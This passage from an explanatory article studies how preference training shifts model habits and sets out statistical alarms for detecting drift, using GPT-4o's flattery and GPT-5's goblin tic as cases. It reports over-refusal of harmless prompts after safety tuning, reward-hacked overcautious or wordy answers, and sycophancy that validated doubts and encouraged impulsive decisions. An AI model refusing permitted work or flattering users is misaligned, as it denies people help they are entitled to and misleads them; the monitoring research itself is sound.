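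The reward model's gap was far larger. It scored strengtheners 2.68 points above weakeners, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 94% win rate. However, the test answers were only openings such as "I think it's", without the capital city that would answer the question. The reward model's training data probably contained few such fragments, so the scores may exaggerate how much it penalises doubt in complete answers.

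Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different training stages and found that base models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while RLHF models did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, the model with only supervised fine-tuning still used more weakeners, which suggests that the style changed during RLHF.

This sequence fits the theory of amplification but does not prove that labelers' dislike of doubt caused the reversal. The GPT-3 models were commercial releases that may have differed in more than RLHF. The Llama 2 chat models went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with their base models cannot separate their effects. The open reward model played no part in training either family. The evidence for each step comes from a different pipeline, and nobody varied the labels while keeping everything else fixed.

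A model that stops writing "I'm not sure" sounds certain to its users, even if it adds no strengtheners. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on answers with strengtheners. They chose to look up about 90% of answers with weakeners.

Misplaced confidence also had a more lasting effect than misplaced doubt. In a 50-round trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had an assistant give five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants then made the right choice in 86% of the rounds where the markers were accurate, compared with 98% after five needlessly doubtful right answers.

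### Rewarding high confidence ratings

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to a causal test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first took one model trained with PPO and another trained with DPO, and compared each with its starting model on a set of common-sense questions. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the starting models gave a fairly wide spread of ratings, while the trained models' ratings clustered near the top.

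The researchers then attached a random high or low confidence rating to the same answer and had the reward models score both versions. The models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, whether or not the answer was good.

To see how this bias affects training, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with PPO in several ways. The standard run used ordinary prompts. A second added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so some of the answers that the reward model scored included ratings. A third used the same prompts as the second, but with a recalibrated reward model, which they had trained to favour high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones.

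| Model, answering common-sense questions directly | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 92.6% |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 93.7% |
| PPO with requests for ratings | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 99.7% |
| Same, with recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89.1% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

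The last two runs differed only in the reward model, yet their implied confidence differed by more than 10 points. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can raise a policy's stated confidence. Standard PPO barely changed stated confidence, probably because few of the answers in training contained a rating. Similarly, bold type in the formatting experiments spread fastest once it appeared in the answers scored during training.

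The effect was extreme on school mathematics problems. In the run with requests for ratings, the model got only 10.5% of them right when it answered without showing its reasoning. Its calibration error was 89.5 points, so it must have stated full confidence almost every time.

Calibration error can fall even as a model grows more confident. When the models reasoned step by step on the same problems, standard PPO raised implied confidence from 98.5% to 99.6%, but the error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. Leng and colleagues describe standard PPO as harmful to calibration, but the error fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B. For Mistral 7B answering directly, the error rose on five of six datasets, each time by less than 2 points. Because calibration error depends on both confidence and accuracy, an auditor should record the two separately.

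RLHF does not always raise stated confidence. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, it rose only when they penalised length. Their runs were short and started from an instruction-tuned model, so much of any shift may have happened earlier.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) still finds calibration errors of 14% to 20% in preference-trained models, whereas pretrained models are typically well calibrated. Benchmarks may be another cause of poor calibration, besides labelers and reward models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A developer who selects models by benchmark score then rewards guessing, even if no labeler dislikes hedging.

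### Preference training that adds hedges

Preference training can also have the opposite effect. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. GPT-4V had rated the answers in the model's preference data. Among pairs of similar length, 60.6% of preferred answers contained a hedge, compared with 55.5% of rejected ones.

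If hedges occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, the hedged answer won about 55% of mixed pairs. If hedges tended to occur in both answers, there would be fewer mixed pairs, so its margin in them would be larger. Either way, the margin was at least as large as in the invented compliment example.

After DPO on this data, the share of answers with a hedge rose on all three test sets:

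| Test set | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% | 55% |

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-3 releases because it uses the same model before and after training. Its main weakness is how hedges are counted. Liang and colleagues controlled for length in the preference pairs but report raw counts for the outputs, so longer answers could account for some of the rise. Their list also includes "slightly" and "relatively", which don't always express doubt.

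To test newer judges, they added hedges, a stock opening and a filler sentence to 96 answers without changing the claims about the image. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the rewritten answers higher on average. Each rewrite combined all three changes, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from hedging.

Recent reward models, by contrast, penalise doubt in answers to factual and reasoning questions. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. Their accuracy in ranking correct answers above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt. A developer could therefore see hedging rise or fall depending on the task and the source of the preference signal.

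Other training stages also affect how much doubt models express. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed the Tülu 3 models through post-training and tested whether they declined questions that lacked necessary information. Their ability to do so dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also reduced it.

Training can restore abstention, but it can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain when it lacked the information to answer. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. It declined 395 of them, and before fine-tuning it had answered 43.2% of those correctly. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning designed to teach abstention raised both the abstention rate on unanswerable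 questions and accuracy on answerable ones. A rising abstention rate is therefore hard to judge without a matching set of answerable questions.

### Refusals and safety caveats

The clearest measurements of over-refusal come from supervised safety tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of refusing harmful requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts after this training, but they also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked harmful. During the early and middle parts of training, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

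The paper attributes this to generalisation. An update that makes refusal more likely on one harmful prompt also affects prompts the model represents similarly. Over-refusal can therefore grow without any labeler preferring it, much as sycophancy grew from preference pairs that contained almost none.

The wording of safety examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared examples that contained a refusal statement with examples that gave only the reasons for declining. Training on refusal statements increased false refusals, while training on reasons alone produced the fewest, with comparable safety.

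The length of the examples did not explain the difference. When the researchers cut the reasons to one sentence, averaging 98 characters against 89 for the refusal statements, compliance with harmless prompts changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. A stock refusal may be easy for a model to reuse on the wrong prompt, whereas a reason is tied to the request.

*FalseReject* (2025) found that training on its examples reduced over-refusal in models without extended reasoning, with little loss of general ability.

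These experiments tested supervised training, so they do not show that RLHF increases refusals. They also cannot separate the influence of labelers from that of written safety rules, because the refusals came from examples that researchers chose. Labelers may reward refusals too, which would fit the preference for short answers that Singhal and colleagues found in a reward model trained on harmlessness judgements. Measuring the effect of preference training would require running the same harmless prompts through a model before and after RLHF.

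There is some qualitative evidence that optimisation can produce refusals as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with a length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. In Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment, a similar penalty led to overconfidence instead.

Evidence on added caveats is even weaker, because refusal counts miss them. A model that answers a question about aspirin counts as complying whether it adds three warnings or none. Some warnings are useful, so an auditor would need to count only those that a competent adviser would leave out.

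### Movement in both directions

RLHF increases hedging in some models but not in others. DPO on AI-judged data increased hedging phrases in image descriptions. In question answering, reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and PPO can push stated confidence close to its maximum. Supervised training clearly can increase refusals, but the separate effect of preference training on refusals and caveats remains unsettled.

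A single hedging score could hide these changes. Suppose the share of answers with a weakener falls from 30% to 20% while the share of refusals rises from 5% to 15%. If no answer contains both, the combined rate stays at 35%, even though the model has become more assertive and less willing to help. An alarm therefore needs a separate count for each behaviour and a two-sided test that detects falls as well as rises. It should also count weakeners separately in right and wrong answers, because losing them from right answers may be an improvement, but losing them from wrong answers removes a warning that users rely on.

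## Building an alarm from output statistics

The alarm compares how often a feature appears in a model's answers with how often it appears in a baseline model's. It should sound when the difference is too large to be chance and large enough to matter. The designer has to decide what to count, how many answers to sample and how many false alarms to accept.

### The procedure

The auditor first fixes the prompts and the sampling settings, because changing either can alter a feature's rate even when the model hasn't changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a template in their plan for auditing emotional style, though they report no results. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety questions. Each model answers every prompt at least five times, with the same system prompt and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling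 is). A second run without the system prompt checks whether its instructions are hiding a habit.

The temperature should be above zero. At zero, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so comparing two models' outputs compares only the peaks of their distributions, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing*. A model's chance of opening with a compliment could rise from 10% to 45% without any of its zero-temperature answers opening with one, before or after the change.

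The default baseline is the starting model. The auditor should keep its weights, or at least a large sample of its answers, so that every later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) can be compared with the same baseline. This makes slow drift easier to detect. If a rate of 10% rises by half a percentage point per checkpoint, detecting the first increase takes about 58,000 answers from each model, while detecting the total rise of three points after six checkpoints takes about 1,770.

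The auditor then lists the features and writes a counting rule for each before looking at the new model's answers. Length, lists, agreement with false claims, hedging words and refusals are obvious candidates. The preference data can suggest others, such as a feature that raters usually prefer when only one of the two answers has it.

The auditor compares each change in the measured rates with a threshold, and repeats the measurement at every checkpoint and within slices, which are subsets of prompts such as health questions or coding tasks. Slices are needed because a habit may be confined to one kind of prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes early policies that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Such advice is often reasonable in a single answer,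 but these policies gave it too often on mildly sensitive questions. An average over all prompts would have diluted this pattern.

Splitting the answers by category reduces precision, however. With 1,000 answers per model, the minimum in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's design, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 14% overall. Within one category of 250 answers, the rate would have to rise to about 19% for the same chance of detection.

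### What one answer reveals and what many reveal

Suppose a feature's rate rises from 10% to 13%. A single answer is then weak evidence of which model produced it. The new model is 1.3 times as likely as the old one to give an answer with the feature, and the old model is 1.03 times as likely as the new one to give an answer without it.

The logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures evidence in nats, and evidence from independent answers adds up. Each answer from the new model provides an average of 0.13 × log(1.3) + 0.87 × log(0.87/0.90), or about 0.005 nats. An auditor who already knows both rates needs 3 nats, or about 650 answers, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

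In practice the auditor has to estimate the rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates.

| Change in rate | Odds from one answer with the feature | Average evidence per answer (nats) | Answers needed from each model |
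|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 1.1 to 1 | 0.0005 | 14,750 |
| 10% to 13% | 1.3 to 1 | 0.005 | 1,770 |
| 10% to 20% | 2 to 1 | 0.044 | 200 |
| 10% to 45% | 4.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 25 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 2 to 1 | 0.0004 | 23,500 |

The last row shows that rare features need much larger samples. A doubling from 10% is easy to detect, but detecting a doubling from 0.1% takes over a hundred times as many answers. A large stored baseline sample reduces the number of new answers needed. If the old rate is effectively known, detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes only about 840 answers from the new model.

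These figures hold only if the answers are independent. Five answers to one prompt give less information about the general rate than one answer to each of five prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, then 1,000 answers, five to each of 200 prompts, estimate the general rate about as well as 333 independent answers. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes much of this problem, because a prompt that elicits flattery from one model tends to elicit it from the other. To get an accurate confidence interval, the auditor can resample whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of single answers.

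### Why the KL log is not enough

The KL divergence from the starting model, which training software usually records, is a weak alarm because a large change in behaviour can require only a small divergence. In the earlier worked example, raising the share of answers containing compliments from 10% to 45% required only 0.41 nats.

For comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the divergence that best-of-N produces.

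| Change to the model's answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Compliments rise from 10% to 45%, with nothing else changed | 0.41 |
| Best of 3 | 0.43 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 |
| Reinforcement learning in Anthropic's 2022 paper | Typically below 100 |
| The summariser that Stiennon and colleagues over-optimised | About 250 |

In a run that ends at 50 nats, the compliments could account for only 0.41 nats, less than 1% of the total. Raising the rate of compliments from 10% to 100% requires only log 10, or 2.3 nats, so any total above 2.3 nats is compatible with a compliment in every answer, in 10% of answers or in none. If the habit affects only one prompt in 20, the 0.41 nats shrink to 0.02 when averaged over all prompts.

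Reporting divergence per token can make the change even harder to see. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.41 nats spread over 200 tokens averages 0.002 per token. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on mathematics, took a logged value of 0.003 as a sign that one run had left the policy close to where it started. In a successful run, the value rose from 0.013 to 0.084. If these are per-token averages, as in many training logs, anyone applying the same standard would conclude that the policy had barely moved, despite the rise in compliments.

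The logged KL divergence can also move in a misleading direction. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, it usually fell during the second half of training, after the policy had raised its reward, yet the final answers were still longer than the starting model's. A simple sampled estimate of the divergence is also noisy, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that it can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

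A rising KL divergence is not a clear warning either, because successful training also raises it. In the Anthropic experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same amount of optimisation, and they warn against using divergence to compare methods. They add that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence.

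The log is still useful for judging how much the policy has changed overall. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence on a newly trained task predicted how much of its earlier skills a model forgot, much better than any measure of change in its weights or activations did. That study measured divergence on the starting model's distribution, whereas RLHF logs usually use the new policy's answers. A developer can use the log to check whether a run has moved the policy, then use feature rates to find which habits have changed.

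### False alarms and trivial changes

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of unchanged features, so an auditor who monitors 1,000 of them can expect about 50 false alarms. One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Each test must then use a 0.005% level, and detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 5,400 answers from each model, three times as many as at the 5% level.

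An auditor can often save effort by testing in two stages, first screening all 1,000 features at the 5% level, then retesting only the flagged ones on fresh answers from both models. Of the 50 false alarms, two or three would be flagged again. Stricter testing makes more sense when each alarm would stop an expensive training run.

Large samples create the opposite problem, because they make trivial changes statistically significant. With a million answers from each model, a rise from 10.0% to 10.1% passes a test at the 5% level, although few developers would retrain a model over it. The alarm therefore needs a minimum effect size as well as a significance test.

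A practical way to set that minimum is to base it on past variation. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million abstracts for words whose use had jumped since the release of ChatGPT. With more than a million abstracts per year, statistical significance alone would have been a weak filter, so they flagged a word if the share of abstracts containing it was more than one percentage point above the expected share, or if the ratio of the two shares passed a cut-off that depended on how common the word was. They set these limits well above the values for most words in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic. A model developer could similarly measure how much feature rates vary between training runs that differ only in random seed, then set the minimum above that variation.

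Under a strict rule, the alarm sounds only when the whole confidence interval lies beyond the minimum. With 1,770 answers per model, a measured rise from 10% to 13% has a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.1 points, which excludes zero but includes a minimum of two points. The auditor would need about 7,800 answers from each model to raise the interval's lower end to two points. A developer can collect more answers when a result falls between the two standards.

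The minimum should also depend on how much harm a feature can do. A two-point rise in bullet-point use matters less than a two-point rise in agreement with false medical claims.

### Monitoring over time

Running a separate test at every checkpoint raises the risk of false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm on an unchanged model. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, deals with this by keeping a running total of the evidence.

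To watch for a rise from 10% to 13%, the auditor keeps a running total, adding log(0.13/0.10), or 0.262, for each answer with the feature and subtracting log(0.90/0.87), or 0.034, for each answer without it. Whenever the total falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero so that a long run of answers without the feature does not delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen limit.

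While the rate is 10%, the total tends to fall by 0.004 per answer and stays near zero. At 13%, it tends to rise by 0.005 per answer. With a limit of 5, the alarm sounds on average about 900 answers after the change, and an unchanged model triggers it about once in 37,000 answers. Raising the limit to 7 delays detection to about 1,300 answers but reduces false alarms to about one in 280,000 answers.

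These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the true starting rate were 11%, the alarm with a limit of 5 would sound about once every 5,000 answers even if the model had not changed. Monitoring hedging requires catching falls as well as rises, so the auditor runs a second total with the old and new rates set for a decrease.

### Errors in the counts and changes in the prompts

A word list or AI judge will miss some answers with the feature and wrongly flag some without it. Suppose it detects 80% of the answers with the feature and flags 5% of those without it. True rates of 10% and 13% then appear as 12.5% and 14.75%. The measured rise is 2.25 points instead of 3, and detecting it takes about 3,650 answers from each model, roughly twice as many as with a perfect count.

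If the auditor knows the error rates, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The same algebra appears in work on AI-assisted writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) found the word "these" in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33% without AI. The gap is 17 points, but at least 25% of the abstracts must have involved AI, because a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Combining many such words raised the estimate to 68%. The change in one phrase's frequency can therefore be much smaller than the share of answers affected.

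Error rates that differ between the two models are a bigger problem than constant ones because they can make the measured rate change when the true rate hasn't. For example, longer answers give a classifier more text in which to find a false match. If training lengthens answers and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8%, the measured rate goes from 12.5% to 15.2% while the true rate stays at 10%. The auditor therefore needs to check samples from both models by hand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking at least 20% of answers with a second method. They also warn that several of their features rely on the same classifier, so an error in it could shift all of them and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

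Changes in the prompts can have the same effect. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of answers to requests for personal advice and in 5% of all others. If advice grows from 20% to 32% of traffic, the overall flattery rate rises from 10% to 13% even though the model hasn't changed. Measuring the rate separately for each type of request and weighting the results by the original traffic shares removes this effect.

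A fixed set of prompts avoids the problem but gradually stops resembling what people ask. Developers may also tune the model to those prompts once the set becomes a release test. Running a fixed set alongside reweighted live traffic addresses both weaknesses if developers keep some of the fixed prompts out of training and tuning.

A baseline can also become outdated. Holzwarth and colleagues had to project human writers' vocabulary forward from trends between 2018 and 2022, and they note that this becomes less reliable each year. An auditor who has kept the starting model can instead rerun it on today's prompts.

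### Finding features that nobody listed

Counting a predefined list of features would not have caught the goblins that multiplied in GPT-5's output, because nobody would have thought to include them. Several methods look for differences without such a list. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare whole outputs, and Kobak and colleagues count every word. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) groups stories by their shared vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusual answers in a reward model's internal representations.

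| Method | What it detected | Sample | Tested on preference training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test (Gao, Liang and Guestrin) | Compressed or watermarked models, with a median detection rate of 77% | 250 answers per model, 10 to each of 25 prompts | No, but it detected supervised fine-tuning |
| Excess vocabulary (Kobak and colleagues) | 454 words with unusual growth in 2024 | 15.1 million abstracts | No |
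| Topic model (Hamilton) | Names and plots that recurred in GPT-3.5's stories | 4,374 stories from three models | Only by comparing commercial releases |
| Outliers in a reward model (Miao and colleagues) | A sharp rise in unusual answers during training | Four models, 15 datasets | Yes, with PPO |

The two-sample test checks whether whole answers from the same model resemble one another more than answers from different models do. The version that worked best measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two samples shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

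The test can be very sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps. Training on code even changed how the model continued Wikipedia passages. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

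A mild rise in one habit is much harder for this test to find. The test estimates a squared distance between two distributions. If only the share of answers showing the habit changes, that distance equals the squared change in the share times the squared distance between answers with and without the habit. A rise of three percentage points therefore produces only 0.0009 (0.03²) of the squared distance between a model that never shows the habit and one that always does. The main experiments also cut answers off at 50 tokens, which would hide a habit that appears at the end of a longer answer.

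Differences in software can change a model's outputs more than the effect being tested for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same kind of test detected compressed versions of small models less than 20% of the time. It also measured large distances between copies of one model running on different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues that ranks each new answer against about 100 reference answers to the same prompt, but this requires the reference model's token probabilities.

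A more basic limitation for preference training is that the test only detects whether two models differ, which a developer who has just trained one of them already knows. A positive result does not identify what changed, so the test is better suited to detecting when a supplier has replaced a model without notice.

Counting every word can show which ones have become unusually common. Kobak and colleagues used the share of abstracts containing each word in 2021 and 2022 to project its share in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual figure. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" exceeded its projection by 5.2 percentage points, which was a much smaller ratio but a larger number of abstracts. Of the 454 flagged words, 379 were stylistic, whereas the words that surged during the pandemic were almost all about its subject matter. The counts cannot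 show which abstracts involved AI, or separate direct use of AI from authors picking up its vocabulary.

A developer's task is easier in one respect, because they can measure the expected word frequencies directly from the starting model. But screening a whole vocabulary takes many answers. If training raises the share of answers containing a word from 0.1% to 1%, the word would appear in about 2 of 1,770 answers before training and 18 of 1,770 after. That gap would be convincing for one word chosen in advance, but among the 26,657 words that Kobak and colleagues screened, up to 11 unchanged words could show a gap that extreme by chance. With 10,000 answers per model, the counts would be about 10 and 100, a difference that chance could not plausibly produce.

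An alarm could also measure repetition itself. The shared-name rate that Mozo Quesada and colleagues use requires no list of suspect names. They split it into repeats of names that were already common in the model's baseline stories and repeats of new ones. When they banned the known names, the models began to repeat others, so an alarm that counted only Elara and Elias would have missed the new repetition.

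Hamilton's topic model likewise revealed that Amara, Rachel and Mary, names nobody had specified, kept appearing in GPT-3.5's stories, whatever kind of narrator the prompt requested. The study cannot show that RLHF caused this, because the three OpenAI models also differed in other training, and an earlier one that had also undergone RLHF was less repetitive.

Habits such as flattery have no fixed vocabulary, so detecting them requires methods that compare meaning. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which a person can recognise, such as praise or legal language. An auditor can run both models' answers through the same reader model and compare how often each feature is active. Or the auditor can show a language model samples from each and ask it to describe the differences.

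Both methods produce candidate differences that still need testing. A language model asked for differences will usually list some even when both samples come from the same source. The auditor should therefore generate candidates from one half of the answers and measure their rates in the other half, with the same correction for multiple tests as before.

**Outliers in a reward model.** Miao and colleagues tested their method on preference training. They trained a reward model to discard details of an answer that don't help predict which answer people prefer. They then mapped the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal space and flagged any new answer whose distance from them was so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Their alarm statistic is the share of answers flagged.

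During reinforcement learning on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately labelled answers as reward hacking if they were overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive, and these answers were consistently among the outliers. An earlier version, *InfoRM* (2024), used a different measure of separation, which also jumped. The pattern did not hold reliably in a standard reward model, so a developer has to train this special kind of reward model to use the method.

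The method is suited to detecting answers that the starting model would rarely have given, but it should largely miss changes in how often the model gives each kind of ordinary answer. For example, the share of answers containing compliments could rise from 10% to 45% while the share of outliers stays near 1%.

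## Two production cases: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI has described two habits that reached ChatGPT's users despite its checks. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter users, and from November 2025 GPT-5 models mentioned goblins and gremlins more often. In both cases the company had statistics on the model's answers or on users' reactions, so the cases test how well such statistics warn of a problem. OpenAI published few of the underlying counts, so outsiders cannot check its explanations.

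### GPT-4o: good results on the wrong measure

When OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model, it often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. The April 2025 candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

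Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the reward tilt positive, so that training encouraged flattery. In an invented example, the tilt starts at −0.15, which discourages flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.06. Any one change leaves the tilt at −0.09, but all three bring it to +0.03. A developer who tested each change separately, and checked only whether it made the model more flattering than the starting model, would approve all three. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

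OpenAI then checked the candidate in several ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Internal experts spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI recorded their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product.

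The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and the expert testers did not explicitly flag it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the users' approval, and it launched the update.

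The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

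The statistics had measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. Thumbs-up ratings were also part of both the new reward and the A/B test, so the test partly measured whether training had achieved its own target. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 50% of others. If flattery triples from 10% of answers to 30%, overall approval rises from 51% to 53%, and the A/B test records an improvement. Counting flattering answers directly would usually detect the change with about 60 answers from each model.

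OpenAI also measured approval too early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may welcome encouragement to quit a job and regret quitting a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

The testers' unease was the better warning, although it did not show what had changed. Someone could have followed it up by reading a few hundred answers and counting the flattering ones. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

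### Goblins: a count with no threshold

The creature words were a verbal tic, which *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a formulaic expression that appears disproportionately often in a model's output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that no drop in an evaluation score or jump in a training metric revealed the tic.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

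OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time, which was reasonable if the words were still very rare. A 175% rise multiplies a rate by 2.75, so the words could have gone from appearing in 1 answer in 10,000 to 2.75, which few users would notice, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75. OpenAI's account does not give the absolute rates. It also does not report how much the rates of other uncommon words varied between releases, which would have shown whether a 175% rise was unusual.

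Even if a word's frequency rises too little to annoy anyone, the rise can be evidence that some part of training favours the word. The November check showed that the words had become more common, but OpenAI did not find the reason until after it launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

By then, staff and users had noticed a larger increase. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one discussion was titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One commenter suggested that such metaphors are useful shorthand for hidden complexity, as in "gremlins in the machine", so a model that explains messy systems might settle on them.

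OpenAI's second analysis found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 27 times the overall average and 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

As OpenAI argues, a general trend in language would have spread more evenly. But the concentration did not prove that training was responsible, because a prompt asking for playful language could produce more goblins by itself. To test the role of training, the company needed to look at the rewards.

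OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This comparison shows the reward tilt in a production system.

The 76.2% figure shows the direction of the bias but not its size. OpenAI says it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, so the bias may not have been mild. The reward was also designed to produce a personality, not simply to record people's choices, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that labelers slightly preferred goblins. The case is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify a quirk in a reward, but weak evidence about whether it amplifies human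 preferences.

The GPT-4o update is closer to that theory because its added reward came from users. But thumbs ratings differ from ordinary preference data in that users rate one answer at a time instead of comparing two, and only some users leave ratings.

### How the habit spread beyond its reward

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, OpenAI tracked mentions with and without that prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The idealised reweighting formula would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

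Equal proportional growth can look unequal in percentage points. If goblin mentions grow tenfold, they might go from 1% to 10% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. An alarm that required a rise of two percentage points would sound only for answers with the prompt. A developer could conclude that the habit was confined to that setting, although it had grown tenfold without the prompt too.

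Training a model on its own answers can strengthen such a habit further. OpenAI describes a loop that begins when training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain creature words. The model then produces those words more often. When developers use its answers for supervised fine-tuning, the model becomes even more likely to produce creature words.

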